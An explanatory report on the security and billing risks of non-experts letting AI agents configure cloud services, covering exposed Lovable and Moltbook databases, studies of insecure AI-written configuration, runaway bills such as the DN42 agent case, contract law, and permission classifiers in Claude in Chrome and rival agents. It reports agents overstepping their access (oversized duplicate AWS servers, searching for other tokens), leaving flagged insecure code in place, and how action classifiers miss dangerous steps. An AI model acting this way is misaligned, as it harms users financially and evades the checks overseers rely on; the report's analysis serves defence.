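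Without such a rule, the app still looks right. The clinic's page would request and show only one patient's bookings, but a stranger could retrieve everyone's from the same database.

The best-known case involves Lovable, a platform that builds apps from a description. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a scan of 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase on March 21, 2025. A script loaded each project's home page, recorded the requests the page sent, and tested whether a changed request would return all the data. The scan found inadequate row-level security in 170 projects, or 10.3 percent. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and API keys.

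The script never logged in or looked beyond the home pages, so it could have missed other exposed data in the same projects. The showcase also wasn't a random sample of Lovable apps, so the share among all of them could be higher or lower. Palmer and his colleague Kody Low worked for Replit, a competitor, but an engineer at another company independently reported the same problem in April.

Lovable added a security scanner that month. According to Palmer, it checked only whether a table had a rule, not whether the rule was right. In May, he tested a site that he says a Lovable employee maintained. Its rules seemed to work for logged-in users, but the database let anyone read and write data without logging in. Palmer added a record that marked his account as paid.

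The public CVE catalogue of software flaws lists the vulnerability with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the entry, notes that Lovable disputes the vulnerability on the grounds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. Customers may have agreed to this in the contract, but it leaves data protection to people who chose Lovable because they couldn't build the app themselves.

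Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same flaw in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he hadn't written any of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found its Supabase key in the page's code within minutes. The key was meant to be public, but the database had no row-level security. Anyone could edit posts and read 1.5 million agents' login tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Wiz traced all this to one configuration setting.

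The repair took four rounds over about three hours. The first two closed data tables that outsiders could read. Wiz then found that outsiders could still change posts, and after the team fixed that, Wiz found another exposed table, which held 29,631 email addresses. The site kept working throughout, so without Wiz the team could easily have stopped after the first round. Schlicht is a developer, and a non-expert would probably find it harder to know when the repair was complete.

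### How many AI-built apps are open

A larger search in 2026 found many more exposed apps but gives a less reliable estimate of the share that expose sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, and that about 5,000 of them, or 1.3 percent, contained sensitive corporate data. PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, which relays WIRED's account of the same research, instead reports that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no login or other protection, and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data.

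Neither version gives the share of all AI-built apps that leak. Red Access searched Google and Bing for apps on the platforms' own domains, according to a WIRED passage quoted by Slashdot. These searches find only public apps that a search engine has listed, and they miss apps on custom domains.

Axios opened several of the exposed apps itself, including one with details of clinical trials across the UK. Red Access reported a hospital app containing summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. The platforms objected that a public app isn't evidence of a breach. Replit pointed out that users choose whether an app is public, and Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Base44 and Lovable also complained that Red Access hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate. But the researchers found that some of the tools made apps public unless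 the user changed the setting, and a non-expert may not know she has a choice.

Deng and colleagues looked for flaws in the apps themselves. They randomly selected 200 live web apps from a collection of open-source projects written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. AI agents audited the code, and two of the researchers then checked each suspected flaw. They found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the apps, or 91 percent.

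These figures measure different kinds of mistake. Of the 1,186 vulnerabilities, 1,051 were in the apps' code and 135, or 11 percent, were in configuration, including secret keys left in public files. For the clinic, a code error would be a page that shows a photo without checking who requested it, and closing the bucket to the public wouldn't fix that. The Red Access cases depended largely on a visibility setting that an owner can change with a click.

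The 11 percent also doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes in a cloud console, because the team started from each project's published files. Those files often don't show changes made by clicking in a console.

### Tests of AI-written cloud configuration

Researchers can test cloud settings more directly by having a model write them as text. Engineers often describe the resources they want in a file, in a language such as Terraform, and a program creates them. Scanners can check the file for risky settings before anything goes live. Writing these files is close to what an agent does when it types commands, but we can only infer that the results apply to an agent clicking through a console.

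In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write AWS configurations for 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and private networks. They asked for each configuration without mentioning security, with general security guidance, and with a detailed list of the checks it had to pass. They then scanned the technically valid files with Trivy and the stricter Checkov.

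When the request didn't mention security, none of the valid configurations from Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 passed Checkov, and 11 passed Trivy. The comparison included roughly 100 to 150 configurations from each model. General guidance to encrypt data, block public access and use secure connections raised the number that passed Trivy from 4 to 102 for Claude, from 5 to 78 for Gemini and from 2 to 51 for GPT-5.4. The clinic owner could paste similar guidance into her request without understanding cloud settings.

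Even with the detailed list, only 23 percent of Claude's configurations passed Checkov, and less than 2 percent of those from the other two did. Newer versions of these models may do better. A file fails if it breaks even one of Checkov's rules, which also cover encryption and record-keeping, so a failure doesn't always mean that strangers can read the data. But *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) also found that when prompts explicitly requested secure configurations, 44 percent of ChatGPT's outputs and 34 percent of Gemini's still had weaknesses and no warning about them.

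People also write faulty configurations, so the failure rate for models should be compared with the rate for people. Shaw (2026, *Compared to What?*) ran three scanners on 1,196 files written by models and 634 written by people. The scanners flagged more problems per resource in small files, so Shaw compared files of similar size. They flagged 3.2 to 3.9 times as many problems per resource in the models' files as in the human-written ones, depending on the model and its settings.

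The gap was 4.9 times for files with a single resource, but only 1.4 times and no longer statistically significant for files with 20 or more. A non-expert's request often involves only one resource, such as the clinic's photo bucket. Shaw points out that short files also get the least scrutiny, because a few lines defining a bucket look obviously correct.

More than half of Shaw's 100 tasks explicitly asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open administrators' port, and a model that follows such a request isn't choosing a bad default. Without those tasks, the models' files still had 2.4 to 4.2 times as many findings as the human ones, depending on the model and how the tasks were sorted. Only 10 to 15 tasks didn't mention security at all, which is too few to show how the models handle such requests. The clinic owner would usually make requests of this kind.

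### Agents and unaided novices

No study appears to have compared an agent with a non-expert doing the same cloud setup by hand. The human-written files in Shaw's comparison came from three public collections, and many were polished examples, so they show what engineers publish, not what a clinic owner would produce. Other research is on developers who write code with an AI assistant. Shaw cites studies in which they wrote less secure code but felt more confident. Deng and colleagues call the evidence mixed, because developers may catch the faults in review.

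An agent could well handle each setting better than a novice. If asked, it can explain row-level security, which the clinic owner has probably never heard of. But a person making a bucket public in Google's console has to confirm the change in a warning box, while an agent using typed commands can skip that step.

A comparison of agents with novices also has to include the people who would have given up without an agent. In a made-up example, 100 non-experts try to put an app online by hand. Ten succeed, and five of those leave data open. With an agent, 90 succeed and 27 of those leave data open. The error rate among apps that get online falls from 50 to 30 percent, but the number of exposed apps rises from 5 to 27 because many more people succeed.

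### Agents that find and repair the errors

Agents are good at finding these mistakes when someone asks them to look. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, AI agents reported 2,125 suspected vulnerabilities, excluding duplicates, and 1,186 were confirmed. The agents also found 95.7 percent of the known flaws in a practice app. Claude Code was one of the auditors and had also built many of the apps, so an agent can find the kind of flaw that it introduces. But almost half of the suspected vulnerabilities were not confirmed, and a non-expert would have trouble telling which ones to ignore.

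A tool can also warn an agent about a loose setting that causes no error. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build web apps, lists a Supabase tool that an agent can call for security notices, including one for missing row-level security. If an agent had to clear those notices before finishing, it would no longer judge its work only by whether the app works. But if the tool checks only that a rule exists, as Palmer complained Lovable's scanner did, the agent could still clear a notice by adding a bad rule.

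To find out what makes an agent avoid creating a flaw, Deng and colleagues replayed 70 of the situations in which a vulnerability had appeared. They started with GPT-5.6 Terra, a current model, and a short request like one from a non-expert. They then changed one thing at a time and ran each version 210 times.

| Change to the original setup | Runs in which the flaw came back |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25.7% |
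| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has a security skill installed | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Stronger model | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | 39.5% |
| Request is detailed and technical | 45.7% |

Asking for code that is ready for production cut the rate by more than half, and a non-expert can do that as easily as an expert. The detailed request did worst, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less judgement. The clinic owner may therefore be better off describing what she wants in plain words than copying technical instructions from a guide. The team picked situations that had already gone wrong once, so the rates would be different in everyday use. The tests also used coding tasks, not console changes.

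Function-fix side effects, the flaws that appear when an agent clears a visible error, were the hardest to prevent. They recurred in 13 of 27 runs with the original setup and in 7 of 27 with either the production request or the security skill.

In 90 of the 434 runs that brought a flaw back, the agent recognised the risk but left the insecure code in place, often with a comment or recommendation. The clinic owner may not understand such a warning, but she can tell the agent to fix the problem it describes. She can then repeat her own test in a private window.

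## Unplanned bills and who pays them

A server ten times larger than a clinic needs causes no error. The clinic's booking app still works, so the owner learns about the mistake from her bill.

Cloud providers charge for usage, much as electricity companies do. Creating a resource starts a meter, and no checkout page shows a total first. The meter may count the hours a server runs, gigabytes stored, data sent out to the internet, or requests to a language model. A server or database that charges by the hour goes on charging until someone removes it, even if nobody uses it.

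The charge also continues after the conversation that started it ends. Say the owner's agent creates a second database to test a change, at a made-up price of $0.50 an hour. The agent reports that the test passed, and she closes the chat. The database keeps running and costs her $360 a month. Switching off a server doesn't always end the charges, because the provider may still bill for the disk that holds its data. A rule that bans the agent from making purchases may not prevent this, because creating a database doesn't look like a purchase.

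### The agent's fee and the cloud bill

The agent's maker charges for the text the model reads and writes, through a subscription, prepaid credit or a price per use. The cloud provider charges separately for what the agent creates, such as a database. Stopping the agent therefore doesn't stop the charges for the database, and an agent stuck in a loop can keep adding charges after the database is deleted.

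*AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes an unplanned bill for the agent itself. Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, says he is not a software developer, so he is one of the few people in these cases who resembles the clinic owner. He asked Codex to revive an ambitious project, and it began reviewing the same data over and over. The agent was running on a computer he reached remotely, and he wasn't checking it because he had a poor connection while travelling in Europe. He had never limited the automatic top-ups, so OpenAI charged him $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days, for a total of almost $500.

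Codex wrote that it had taken the project prompt "too literally", although it had also written that prompt. Like the PocketOS confession, this explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong.

A subscription with usage limits can prevent unplanned bills because the agent stops when it reaches the limit, though some users find that a nuisance. *How My First Claude Code on AWS Bedrock Experiment Cost Me $8.43* describes a developer who moved from an Anthropic subscription to Bedrock, partly to escape the limits on each five-hour session and each week. On Bedrock, the subscription's limits no longer apply, and the agent's fee goes on the same AWS bill as any servers it creates. The developer spent $8.43 in a day and credits budget alerts with preventing a larger bill.

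### Why the alert comes late

A budget alert is a notice that recorded spending has passed a chosen amount. It doesn't stop the spending by itself, and recorded spending can be well behind actual spending. InfoQ reports that AWS Budgets, the tool that sends AWS's alerts, relies on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old.

Once spending has passed the budget, a simple formula estimates how much more the customer loses:

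loss before a person intervenes = hourly spending × (billing delay + time to notice + time to stop)

The provider determines the billing delay. How soon the customer notices a charge depends on when she reads her email, and how soon she stops it depends on whether she can find the right resource and remove it without breaking her app. A non-expert will probably be slowest at the last step. She could ask the agent that created the resource to delete it, but she'd have trouble checking that it had picked the right one.

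How long it takes someone to notice a charge can matter far more than the billing delay, even at a company with plenty of engineers. Jacobs's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* relays a Financial Times report on an internal project that used Claude to match author information with product listings. The project went 860 percent over budget, and Amazon, which sells billing tools to its cloud customers, didn't notice for five months. Another project ran up $134,000 in extra costs, which took more than two weeks to catch. These were companies' own AI projects, not agents working in a cloud console, but a clinic owner who never opens the billing page could easily miss a small charge for as long.

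### The DN42 bill

DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise using the technology that runs the internet. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, gives a first-hand account of an agent that tried to join it. Together with InfoQ's report, it gives this sequence:

1. On May 9, 2026, an agent posting as JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. It explained that its instructions didn't allow it to write code in the registry. Members told it to read the registration guide.
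2. The operator had given the agent full access to AWS and a deadline in the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The job was a port scan, which checks what services each address on a network offers.
3. The agent decided that it needed five m8g.12xlarge servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection. It added load balancers, which spread traffic between servers, and Lambda functions, small programs that AWS runs on demand. It wanted to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case something failed.
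4. It described all this in a CloudFormation template, a file from which AWS creates resources, and applied the template repeatedly. This created duplicates of the whole set.
5. The operator shut the agent down after about a day, having noticed the problem when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

DN42 members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have been enough, and many of them run their own part of the network on servers of about that size. Nothing suggests that the agent was malfunctioning when it chose the five servers. It aimed for speed and spare capacity, which are sensible goals for a large company's network, but this was a hobby network.

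The bill averages about $272 an hour over 24 hours. At that rate, the agent would pass a $50 budget in about 11 minutes, but the alert might arrive up to a day later. The table applies the formula to this rate and to the much slower spending in the Bedrock experiment. It assumes a 24-hour billing delay and a customer who takes eight hours to notice the alert, perhaps because she is asleep.

| Case | Average hourly spending | Loss if she needs 1 hour to stop it | Loss if she needs 24 hours to stop it |
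| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code on Bedrock, $8.43 in a day | $0.35 | About $12 | About $20 |
| DN42 | $272 | About $9,000 | About $15,200 |

The same late alert is good enough for the developer on Bedrock and nearly useless at the DN42 rate.

Actual spending in the DN42 case was uneven because each copy of the template added to the hourly cost. Suppose the agent had added one identical copy at the start of every hour. For the bill to reach $6,531.30 in 24 hours, each copy would have to cost about $21.77 an hour. The bill would pass $50 after about an hour and 40 minutes, but after 12 hours it would be only about $1,700, roughly a quarter of the final amount. When an agent keeps creating resources, stopping it halfway through can save much more than half the money.

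DN42 members may have added to the bill. According to Lan Tian, they set out to waste the agent's outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, and to trap it in pointless work. An agent that has someone's AWS key and talks to strangers gives them a way to run up that person's bill without stealing the key.

The case shows how much one agent with full access can spend in a day. An expert might have noticed the servers sooner, but the operator is anonymous and nobody knows how much they understood about AWS, so the case isn't evidence that non-experts are more likely to let this happen.

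### Claude and the missing alarm

AWS also offers Cost Anomaly Detection, which learns a customer's usual spending and sends an alert when spending is unusual. This could help someone who doesn't know what budget to set, but the tool runs about three times a day on the same late billing data, so AWS warns that it can take up to 24 hours to detect a problem. It also needs ten days of history before it can find anomalies in a service that is new to the customer. If the clinic owner's agent turned on a new service and overspent on the first day, the tool would have no earlier spending on that service for comparison.

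AWS made the comparison faster in November 2025 (AWS, 2025). The tool now compares the latest 24 hours with equivalent earlier periods, instead of comparing an unfinished day with complete ones. This removes one source of delay, but the tool still has to wait for the billing data.

Until August 2026, Cost Anomaly Detection also didn't monitor charges for Claude on Bedrock. Customers use Claude through Bedrock much as they use Amazon's own models, but AWS billed it as a product from AWS Marketplace, where other companies sell to AWS customers, and the tool left out Marketplace products. The charge appeared under "Anthropic, PBC". A note in AWS's user guide mentioned the gap and told customers to use AWS Budgets instead, which included those charges.

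In 2026, The Register reported on a customer's $30,000 bill for Claude on Bedrock, which anomaly detection missed for this reason. Later summaries disagree about what caused the usage, so the case is better evidence of a gap in anomaly detection than of an agent's error. A non-expert could easily have turned on anomaly detection and believed that it covered the whole bill. To learn that it didn't, she would have had to find the note and recognise that it applied to the model she was using.

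On August 19, 2026, AWS (2026) announced that the tool now monitors Claude and other third-party models on Bedrock with no setup, and that its alerts break down the cost by service, account, region and type of use.

Billing notices can also be wrong. On July 17, 2026, a customer who normally pays AWS about five cents a month received a bill of $2.5 billion for one storage bucket that nobody had touched since 2023. *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion* (Toohey, 2026) reports that a fault in AWS's billing system caused the error and that other customers saw false totals too. An engineer would probably guess from the size of the bill that it was a mistake. But if the clinic owner got a more believable false bill, for $2,500, and told her agent to do whatever it took to stop the charges, it might delete the patients' photos.

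A bill can keep rising after the customer tries to stop the charges. Tom's Hardware quotes a Reddit user in Japan whose bill grew from $44,000 to $128,000 after they paused the API. Late billing data could explain some of the increase, because charges for usage before the pause would still be arriving after it. The first total a customer sees during an incident may therefore be much too low.

### Asking for the money back

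The DN42 operator got about 71 percent off the bill, but Albergotti got nothing. He had Codex write to OpenAI's customer service, which answered through a chatbot, and he passed messages between the two. He didn't speak to a person at OpenAI until he contacted its press department. Jesse Davies, the consultant who forgot about a published key, had a meeting scheduled with Google managers when Tom's Hardware wrote about him.

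Companies give these refunds at their own discretion. The known cases can't show how often companies agree, because a customer who gets a quick refund has little reason to post about it. They also involve people who could attract attention. Albergotti is a journalist, and Davies's bill made the news. The clinic owner would have to use the ordinary support form to explain what her agent had created and why she hadn't wanted it, and she may not know either of those things.

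The DN42 operator argued that a refund was due because the AI agent, not a human, had made the mistake. The companies' contracts give little support for that argument.

### What the contracts say

The AWS Customer Agreement makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. It makes no exception for AI agents. If the clinic owner gives an agent her login and it creates five large servers, AWS can charge her for them.

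AWS takes the same position on its own FinOps Agent, which is still in preview and investigates cloud costs for customers. The agent can query billing data, write tickets and post messages, but it can't shut down a server. AWS's *Agent guardrail controls* page makes the customer responsible for all decisions and actions based on using the agent, and for "failures to take action". It also warns that the agent may misidentify the cause of an unusual charge. A clinic owner who relied on its diagnosis and deleted the wrong database would bear that loss too.

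Amazon applied similar reasoning to itself after the Financial Times linked a December 2025 AWS outage to an AI tool. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and said any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. The outage affected Cost Explorer, the service customers use to look up their charges, in one region. Amazon's reasoning is fair for an engineer who knows how to set a role, but it makes a non-expert responsible for an error she used the agent to avoid.

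She would have little more success with the agent's maker, because Google and Anthropic also hold the user responsible for the agent's mistakes. OpenAI kept Albergotti's money even though its agent had written the prompt and then followed it in a loop.

Losses from deleted data are usually harder to recover than an unwanted charge, because the provider can cancel a charge but may have no copy of a deleted database. The AWS agreement also generally limits AWS's liability to what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months. For a clinic that pays $15 a month, that would be $180, however much it cost to rebuild the patients' records. If the agent exposed the photos, American health privacy law would generally require the clinic to notify the patients, regardless of what software had changed the setting.

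### What the law adds

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every US state except New York has adopted, has rules for contracts made by computers. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. The definition is broad enough to cover both an AI agent and the AWS interface that receives its commands.

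Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing. The clinic owner therefore can't escape a charge merely by showing that she never saw the agent create the server. AWS may not need this rule for an ordinary server, because she accepted its terms when she opened the account. Section 14 matters more if the agent signs up for something new, such as another company's product in AWS's marketplace.

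Section 10 offers a possible way out. It lets an individual cancel the effect of an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 items instead of 10, if all of these are true:

- The other side's program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
- The individual promptly reported the error after learning of it and made clear that she hadn't intended the order.
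- She took reasonable steps to return what she had received.
- She hadn't used it or benefited from it.

A company can't remove this right in its contract, so the responsibility clause in the AWS agreement wouldn't settle the matter. But section 10 is hard to apply to a cloud bill. A customer can't return hours of server time, and a provider could argue that a page summarising the order, or the option to delete the server, gave her a chance to correct the error. That argument would be weaker if the agent had sent a single typed command and AWS hadn't asked for confirmation.

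It's also unclear whose error it was. The drafters' commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool and generally holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. If the AI agent's order therefore counts as the clinic owner's, she could reply that its error also counts as hers, as section 10 requires. That reply might work for a duplicated template, which looks like an accidental double order. It is less likely to work for an oversized server, because choosing one looks more like bad judgement and the section was written for slips. In the same commentary, the drafters anticipated autonomous programs and left courts room to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

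An approval prompt could make her position worse. If she clicked yes on a command she didn't understand, the provider could cite the click as proof that she had reviewed the order and could have stopped it.

No published ruling or regulator's guidance from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle who pays when a customer's AI agent runs up a cloud bill. Two older decisions from outside the United States address similar questions. In one of them, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. A cloud customer with an agent is closer to the airline's position than to the passenger's, because the airline was using the chatbot and the passenger was relying on it.

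In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault. The exchange reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. The court looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program to decide whether one side had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake, because the program could do only what it had been written to do. That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI decided that a hobbyist's scan needed five large servers, and neither did the customer.

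The clinic owner should take the same steps whether she relies on section 10 or on the provider's goodwill. She should have someone remove the unwanted resources, and she should tell the provider in writing, on the day she finds out, that she never meant to order them. The saved session and activity log can support her explanation. She should avoid using the oversized server until it is removed, even if the booking app runs better on it.

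## Checks built into the agent

The contracts hold the clinic owner responsible for changes she can't judge, so she depends on checks that stop a bad change before it happens. The companies that make agents build several such checks into them. Some rely on the user's answer to a question and others work without her, a difference that matters if she can't tell whether a change is right. A good test case is the clinic's bucket, where the agent fixes failing uploads by letting everyone on the internet read the patients' photos.

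### Three modes in Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome has three permission modes, which the user picks from a menu on the chat box.

| Mode | When Claude stops to ask | What reviews each action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manually approve | Before each action, or once for a whole plan | The user |
| Automatically approve | When a check blocks an action and Claude needs her decision | A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe |
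| Skip all approvals | Almost never | Nothing |

Manual approval works differently in the extension's two side panels, according to Anthropic. In the classic panel, Claude writes a plan listing the websites it will use and the approach it will take, and the user approves the plan as a whole. In the newer Cowork panel, Claude starts without a plan, and the user can allow each action once, deny it, or allow all actions on the website. The last option is too broad for a cloud console, because a user who chooses it when Claude asks to name a storage bucket also allows Claude to make the bucket public.

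Automatic approval is the default in the Cowork panel, so the classifier is used unless the owner changes the setting. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that this mode would also become the default for new sessions in most of its apps. For work that involves money or important files, Anthropic advises users to watch closely or consider going back to manual approval. That makes sense for an expert, but manual approval would make the check depend on the clinic owner's own knowledge, which the classifier doesn't need.

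The bans on purchases and permanent deletions apply in every mode. Claude also needs the user's explicit permission in every mode to change permission settings, grant authorisations or enter potentially sensitive information. Anthropic doesn't explain how this requirement fits with the skip mode, in which Claude supposedly never pauses.

A ban protects the clinic owner whether or not she understands the action, as long as the ban covers it. Anthropic bans "purchases or financial transactions" but doesn't specify whether creating a resource that the provider charges for counts as one. Its examples of permanent deletion are emptying the trash and deleting emails, files or messages, and don't include deleting databases or servers. The owner could tell Claude to ask before creating anything that costs money. She would still have to decide whether the clinic needs the resource, but she would know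 that it isn't free.

### How the action classifier decides

Claude in Chrome's classifier uses the same mechanism as auto mode in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. It compares each action with what the user originally asked for and blocks a mismatch. Anthropic has described the Claude Code version in more detail:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without the classifier. So do edits to files in the project folder.
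2. For other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and a list of what the agent has done. Anthropic removes Claude's own explanations, so that the agent can't argue its way to approval. It also removes web pages and other results, because they may contain hostile instructions.
3. A fast first stage allows or flags the action and leans towards flagging. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flags.
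4. The classifier applies more than 20 rules about dangerous actions, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or turning off logs. It also looks at what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

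The browser version can receive a screenshot, which it probably needs because a click's position is hard to interpret without one. But the screenshot may contain the kind of hostile text that Anthropic keeps away from the Claude Code version.

The classifier could stop some of the worst failures without any help from the user. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hits a login error and starts searching files for other access tokens, much as the agent at PocketOS did. The classifier blocks the search, and the user doesn't have to know what a token is. PocketOS was using Cursor, so its agent ran without this classifier.

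The fallback in step 5 helps her less because it relies on her to check the agent's work, which she cannot do. After repeated blocks, which are a sign that something is wrong with the session, Claude Code starts asking her to judge each action.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic has published results from several tests of the classifier in Claude Code.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Number | Share missed |
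| --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases in which Claude went beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not given | 7% |

The 52 real cases, which are the closest to ordinary work, come from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. False alarms occurred on only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions, and after one the agent usually just has to try again.

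In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly counted something the user had written as consent. For instance, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

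Apollo's attacks were deliberately malicious. The classifier originally missed 12 percent of them, and Anthropic reduced this to 7 percent by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Among the attacks Apollo had withheld from Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught.

For the clinic owner, the most relevant comparison is between auto mode and her own judgement. The paid testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands they saw, and Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped 89.0 percent of the same commands. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the share caught to only 89.6 percent.

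Anthropic also used a model to grade harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent with auto mode. Users had chosen their own modes, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

An outside test was much less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) used tasks about running software systems, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service, with a clear goal but a deliberately ambiguous scope. Auto mode missed 81 percent of the risky actions, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, partly because edits to project files never reach the classifier. Non-experts often make ambiguous requests without meaning to, so they may get worse results than Anthropic's own figures suggest.

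All these tests used Claude Code, whose users are mostly developers. Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude in Chrome gives results only for prompt injection, so it is unknown how often that product's classifier misses an honest mistake in a cloud console. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but the owner of the clinic's live booking app can't do that.

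### Two gaps for a user who can't judge

The following two gaps are inferences from how the checks work, and nobody appears to have measured either with non-experts.

A change can match the request and still be harmful. Suppose patients at a clinic report that the links to their photos don't work, and the owner writes, "Make the links open for everyone." She means every patient, but the agent takes her literally and makes the storage bucket public.

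| | Safe change | Harmful change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fits the request | The app shows each patient their own photos, and the classifier allows it | Everyone on the internet can read the photos, and the classifier may allow it |
| Goes beyond the request | The agent turns on backups, and the classifier may block it | The agent deletes the bucket, and the classifier should block it |

Besides comparing actions with requests, the classifier has a rule against sending private data outside, even when the user asks for it. That rule might cover a public bucket of patients' photos. The classifier also blocked the overly powerful role in Anthropic's billing case, but there the role was recognisably too broad because the user had asked for read-only access. The clinic owner's sentence about the links makes the harmful change look authorised, and most of the classifier's misses on Anthropic's real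 cases happened for that reason.

The agent can't be relied on to notice the problem either. In the SEAM test, where a booking could endanger the guest, Zhou and colleagues checked whether agents had seen the dangerous fact before they acted. They tried putting the fact in different places. For three of these, the DeepSeek agent loaded the page containing the fact before deciding in every run, yet 39 to 87 percent of the runs ended in the harmful booking. The best Claude and GPT models did far better on SEAM overall, but an agent changing cloud settings may still go ahead with "Public to internet" on its screen.

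It would help if agents asked what the user meant, but *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents given incomplete instructions, found that they seldom ask when the user has left a limit unstated. It recommends stating limits before the work starts, including what data the agent may use and which changes need approval. The clinic owner can state some of these limits without technical knowledge. For example, the owner could write, "Each patient may see only their own photos, and nobody else may see them." This gives the classifier a rule that a public bucket clearly violates.

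The second gap comes from the rule that Claude must have explicit permission to change permission settings. If the agent recognises the bucket's access rule as a permission setting, it has to stop and ask the owner, who is the person least able to judge the most dangerous change in the job. In the earlier illustration, a non-expert caught about 7 percent of bad changes. If the agent always asked about the risky ones, she would catch 8 percent, because being asked does not help her judge whether a change is safe.

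Rules that require extra confirmation before high-risk actions are popular. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes one for a list of actions that includes changes to security settings. The rule protects a user who didn't want any access settings changed, because she can refuse. But the clinic owner asked for working photo links and expects some setting to change, so she has little reason to refuse.

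### OpenAI's and Google's browser agents

OpenAI's cloud browser asks the user before it opens a new website. She can instead have ChatGPT review each address and ask only if it looks unsafe, or let it open any site. Approving a site doesn't approve every action on it, and Notebookcheck reports that ChatGPT asks her to confirm each booking and payment. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an extension for sites where the user is already logged in. One of the extension's settings lets her turn off the question about new websites.

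Asking users to approve each website suits shopping better than cloud work. A non-expert can tell that a strange shop's address is wrong, but safe and harmful changes to a storage bucket both happen at the same Google address in the cloud console.

Before a consequential action, OpenAI advises users to check the website, the details of the item or service, any price or account changes, and the action itself. The clinic owner can check a price, but she would have more trouble checking the action itself. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* also advises users to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong account, which she can do because she knows her own email address. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's agent also has a "watch mode" that requires the user's supervision on certain sites, but it doesn't explain what is on the screen.

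Besides payments and terms of service, Gemini's auto browse may hand account creation over to the user. Google also aims to have it ask before it submits a web form or opens a site with highly sensitive health data. Almost every change in a cloud console involves submitting a form, so an agent that followed this rule strictly would ask constantly and cause approval fatigue. Google lists completing a purchase without permission among the possible mistakes. For Gemini Spark, another Google agent that can use auto browse, Google asks the user once before each web task, when nobody yet knows what settings the agent will choose.

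Google also uses a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which works apart from the web pages the agent reads, so hostile text can't easily influence it. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only the metadata of a proposed action, which describes the action without the page's content, and vetoes the action if it doesn't fit the user's goal. This protects well against a hijacked agent, but it shares the first gap with Anthropic's classifier. If the metadata showed only a click on "Save" at Google's address, the critic also couldn't distinguish a public bucket from a private one.

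### A review of permission systems

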